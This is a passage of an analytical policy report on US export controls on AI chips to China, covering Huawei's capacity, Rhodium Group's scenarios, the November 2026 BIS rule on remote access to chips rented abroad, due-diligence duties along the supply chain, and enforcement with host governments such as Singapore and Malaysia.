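Huawei also isn't very self-reliant yet. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. American controls also keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories probably won't be able to print circuits as fine as TSMC's before 2030.

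The controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. But they also restricted Huawei's access to memory and chipmaking machines, so it couldn't make enough chips for those customers. This second effect has been much larger so far. It is hard to say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, because Beijing was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022.

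The effect of chip controls on Chinese models is less clear. Those models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and a shortage of chips is a likely reason. But Chinese developers have also used smuggled and rented chips and trained on answers copied from American models, which would have narrowed the gap. The shortage probably limits how many customers they can serve and how many experiments their researchers can run more than it lowers their best model's scores.

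### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in December what two different policies would do. In one, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use:

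| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, enforcement matters most, because Chinese factories can't yet make substitutes for the chips that enforcement would keep out. By 2030, much depends on how far those factories have advanced, which the US government can influence but not control.

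The table can also be used to test the claim that strict controls backfire. Suppose the critics are completely right, and strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking grow quickly while dealmaking keeps it slow. The American lead in 2030 would be fivefold either way, and strict enforcement would still have produced a much larger lead in 2027. On these figures, the controls would reduce American sales to China but not the American lead in 2030. The critics could still be right about the 2030s, when a strong Chinese chip industry would also be selling to other countries.

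Rhodium Group regards stopping smuggling and unregulated renting as a precondition for both strict enforcement and deals with Beijing. Deals depend on it because a Chinese company has little reason to accept American conditions on a licensed chip if it can get a better one from a smuggler.

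## Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese laboratory can train a model on Nvidia's best chips without importing any, by renting them in a data centre abroad. This was usually legal until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for large rentals to Chinese companies. The rule gives BIS strong leverage over data centres that want more American chips, but much less over those that already have enough.

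### How a rental works

The customer signs a contract with a data-centre owner or a cloud company to rent a set number of chips for a set period. It sends its software and training data to the data centre, and its engineers run the job from China. When the job is finished, they download the model's weights, which the customer keeps after the rental ends.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the job comes to:

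10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is roughly a third of the 10²⁶-operation threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights. The rental would cost about $43 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, and no chip would cross a border during the job.

American rules covered the earlier shipment of the chips to Malaysia. But the seller had to check the buyer, a Malaysian company, and generally not the buyer's future customers. The Shanghai laboratory couldn't have bought the same chips itself, even to keep them in Malaysia. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence wherever the company operates. The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had until further notice, but it didn't define the term, as the law firm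 Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out.

These rules did not cover renting because BIS treated it as a service rather than an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips without a licence.

The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. An American server company sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company, which installed them in Jakarta for a Shanghai AI developer to use. BIS was still refusing to license Blackwell chips for China at the time, but these chips had gone to Indonesia.

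Some rentals were illegal even then. If the Malaysian owner was only a front for the Shanghai laboratory, the seller needed a licence to supply the chips. A provider could also break the law by knowingly helping a customer with certain weapons or military-intelligence work.

Nobody outside these companies can measure the whole market, because the contracts are private. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips. If all of them stayed abroad and served Chinese customers, they would make up about 5% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China, and more if many were newer chips. Rhodium Group estimates that the American lead in computing power in 2027 would grow from sixfold to twelvefold if the US government blocked remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. That implies that these three sources will otherwise supply about half of Chinese companies'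 computing power, though it doesn't show how much of that half is rented.

### What the November rule requires

Officials had been working on a remote-access rule since at least August. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said then that the rule was aimed at access through Thailand and Singapore, and mentioned doubts about whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue it. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the finished rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, though the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea for it.

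BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. It contains two separate licence requirements:

| | Remote access | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies | Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them there |
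| Where it applies | Data centres in any foreign country | The five countries |
| Whose headquarters matter | The data centre's customers' | The company's that receives the chips |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommendation systems | Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, subject to reporting |

These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The remote-access requirement, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers data centres "wherever located", so a data centre in Norway needs a licence to supply a Chinese customer on this scale. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the requirement as covering data centres in the embargoed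 countries.

The five countries are on the list because BIS considers their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Older licence requirements still apply to many more destinations, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access requirement covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, including chips built into foreign-made equipment, but not high-bandwidth memory. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

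The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that BIS introduced in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chips in the example do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each has a TPP of 16,000. It takes about 750 of them, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, to reach the threshold. The Shanghai laboratory's 10,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 13 times the threshold.

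A laboratory that stayed just below the threshold would need more than three years to finish the 90-day job. But it could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, in a little over five months on 750 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent an undeclared frontier training run in one place, but not to stop a Chinese company from training a smaller model or running one for its customers.

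BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads as one system. This makes it harder to split a large training run between sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The work of running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can serve its own users.

### Chips that are already abroad

BIS controls the sale and use of chips rather than declaring that renting them out is an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers above the threshold. If the data centre takes on those customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence, because American export law treats a change in how an item is used abroad as a transfer of that item. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

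BIS has a harder case against operators that were already serving Chinese companies, because their chips arrived before the rule and are still used the same way. These operators must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but one that has all the chips it needs can keep renting them out, and may have a good defence if BIS accuses it of a violation. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule.

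The rule doesn't seem to cover chips that have never left the United States, because nobody has exported or transferred them abroad. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Virginia may therefore not need a licence under the rule. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models, but it left office without finalising the proposal.

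BIS's November rule also repeals a control that would have applied after the rental, the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for closed weights. The requirement extended to weights that foreign data centres produced with American chips. The Shanghai laboratory's 90-day run would have been too small to need a licence, but the same 10,000 chips would have reached the threshold in a little under ten months.

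### What each company has to find out

Several companies may stand between Nvidia and the person who uses its chips. A server maker in Taiwan might sell to a data-centre owner in Malaysia, which leases the servers to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company might then rent capacity to a software firm that is buying it for the Shanghai laboratory. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to the chips, so every company in the chain matters, but each one normally knows only its own customer.

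The server maker has to find out who owns the Malaysian company, which customers it plans to serve and how much capacity they will get. Under the EAR, a seller that is aware something is highly probable is treated as knowing it, so it can't protect itself by not asking. But its duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. The buyer can sign its first Chinese customer months later, and the server maker may never hear about it.

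The data-centre owner has to keep checking who uses the chips after they arrive. It can see how much power the servers use and which company pays for them. But if it leases whole servers to a cloud company, it usually can't see who logs in to them, so it has to make the cloud company promise to disclose large customers and let it inspect the records.

The cloud company is in the best position to identify the user. It has the contract, the payments, the network addresses and a record of how many chips each account uses. The rule also requires it to do "robust due diligence" on whether its customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the embargoed countries or Macau.

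Shell companies can hide who controls a customer. A firm registered in Singapore last month may have a local director, a local bank account and no visible connection to China, but be controlled by someone in Shanghai. Its parent may own it through companies in places that don't publish shareholders' names. A laboratory can also have real influence over a company it doesn't own, through a loan or a contract to buy everything the company produces. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so an honest cloud company may be unsure whether it applies to a startup whose Chinese founders have moved their head office to Singapore.

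Reselling adds to the difficulty. Cloud companies often buy spare capacity from each other, and resellers can split one large contract into hundreds of small ones, each far below the threshold. The original provider sees a respectable foreign reseller, while the last company in the chain sees a small customer.

These checks are still much easier than the nationality checks that the June order would have required of Anthropic. A customer that rents 750 chips for a year at $2 an hour each pays about $13 million, so the provider can afford to investigate it. There are also far fewer such customers than chatbot users. A provider can visit the customer's office, ask for audited accounts and check whether a firm of that size plausibly needs so many chips.

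BIS already asks for similar information about some chips. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says that the January rule on H200s requires exporters to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent is. A list helps investigators because a false entry is evidence of a lie, even if nobody notices it at the time.

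The exemption for recommendation systems may be harder to police than the identity of the customer. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what each person sees, and BIS considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can also train a language model. To tell the difference, a provider has to know what its customer is running, which customers pay to keep private. The pattern of use may offer a clue, since training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, whereas the demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of users.

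### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, but it wasn't law when BIS issued its rule in November. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

The bill would let the Commerce Department directly control a foreigner's remote use of an American chip, without needing a shipment or transfer to regulate. That would help where the November rule is weakest, on chips that arrived abroad before the rule and chips in the United States. The bill would also make the rule harder to challenge in court. BIS based the rule on its existing powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and Wiley says the rule "materially narrows" the old exception for cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

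Congress could put the control on a firmer legal footing by passing the bill, but BIS would still have to investigate who is behind a shell company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is therefore partly right that the government already has all the rules it needs.

### How companies and governments have responded

Rhodium Group counts Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who argue that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. This is a better argument for renting chips than for selling them, because a provider can cut off a tenant in an afternoon but a seller can't recall a chip from Shenzhen. But the tenant keeps any model it has already trained. The Shanghai laboratory has its model after 90 days, and ending the lease then only affects the next one.

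Part of the rule favours American cloud companies, which can keep sending chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence for each shipment, while local competitors have to apply. In return, the American companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption doesn't cover the remote-access requirement, so an American company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent a large cluster of chips to Alibaba.

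The industry will probably object through public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre and cloud companies to consider raising their concerns, especially about the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with many sites may have to separate the capacity it sells to Chinese customers from the rest.

Singapore responded within a day. Its ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and discussing the scope of the controls with American officials, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does "not condone" companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital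 development and information, said the two governments would stay in contact about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the rule could end South-east Asia's data-centre boom. That seems too strong as long as American companies can keep building there, but local owners who borrowed money expecting Chinese tenants may be in financial trouble. In October, Megaspeed was still building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, in southern Malaysia.

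### Enforcing the rule without other governments

BIS can do a good deal by itself, because data centres need new chips every few years and Nvidia dominates the supply. In the five countries, a locally owned data centre now has to apply for a licence before it buys chips, and BIS can refuse unless the owner provides its customer list. BIS can also put a cheating operator on the Entity List without anyone's permission, as it did with Megaspeed. Large Chinese companies are also reluctant to hide everything they rent, because they have auditors and, in Alibaba's case, American shareholders.

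This leverage is much weaker outside the five countries. A data centre in Japan generally needs no licence unless it serves Chinese customers above the threshold, so BIS receives no application and depends on the company to report itself. An operator with enough chips can also run them profitably for several years before it needs to replace them.

BIS needs help to get evidence about rented chips. Counting servers in a warehouse doesn't help, because a rented chip stays where it is supposed to be. Investigators have to see contracts, payments and access logs, but a Malaysian company doesn't have to show them to the dozen or so officers BIS has abroad, and local privacy or banking law may forbid it. American investigators can still get evidence when the money or the records pass through an American bank or cloud company, or when an employee talks to them.

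Host governments have also promised less than Washington might like. Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, which helps against smuggling but doesn't stop a customer from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. Singapore can prosecute someone who lies to a server supplier about who will use the servers, but openly renting chips to a Chinese company is not in itself a crime there. Singapore's government has said it doesn't condone breaking American law, but that statement doesn't commit it to enforcing that law.

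Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. The people and companies involved could face temporary export bans. Penalties on a whole country would also be costly for the United States. Malaysia, for example, packages and tests about 13% of the world's computer chips, so restricting its exports would hurt American manufacturers. Punishing a single data centre would be easier, but American officials would need evidence that only the local government can readily obtain.

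Under an earlier programme, begun in October 2024, BIS could approve trusted foreign data centres in advance, so that exporters could supply them without separate licences. In exchange, operators might have to provide detailed information about their customers, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This suits governments that want data centres but are less keen to police them for the United States.

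Singapore may be moving towards a similar bargain. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported on November 18 that the two governments would follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology. If Singapore gets easier access to chips in return for requiring its data centres to open their customer records to Singaporean inspectors, BIS would learn far more than it could by threatening the data centres from Washington.
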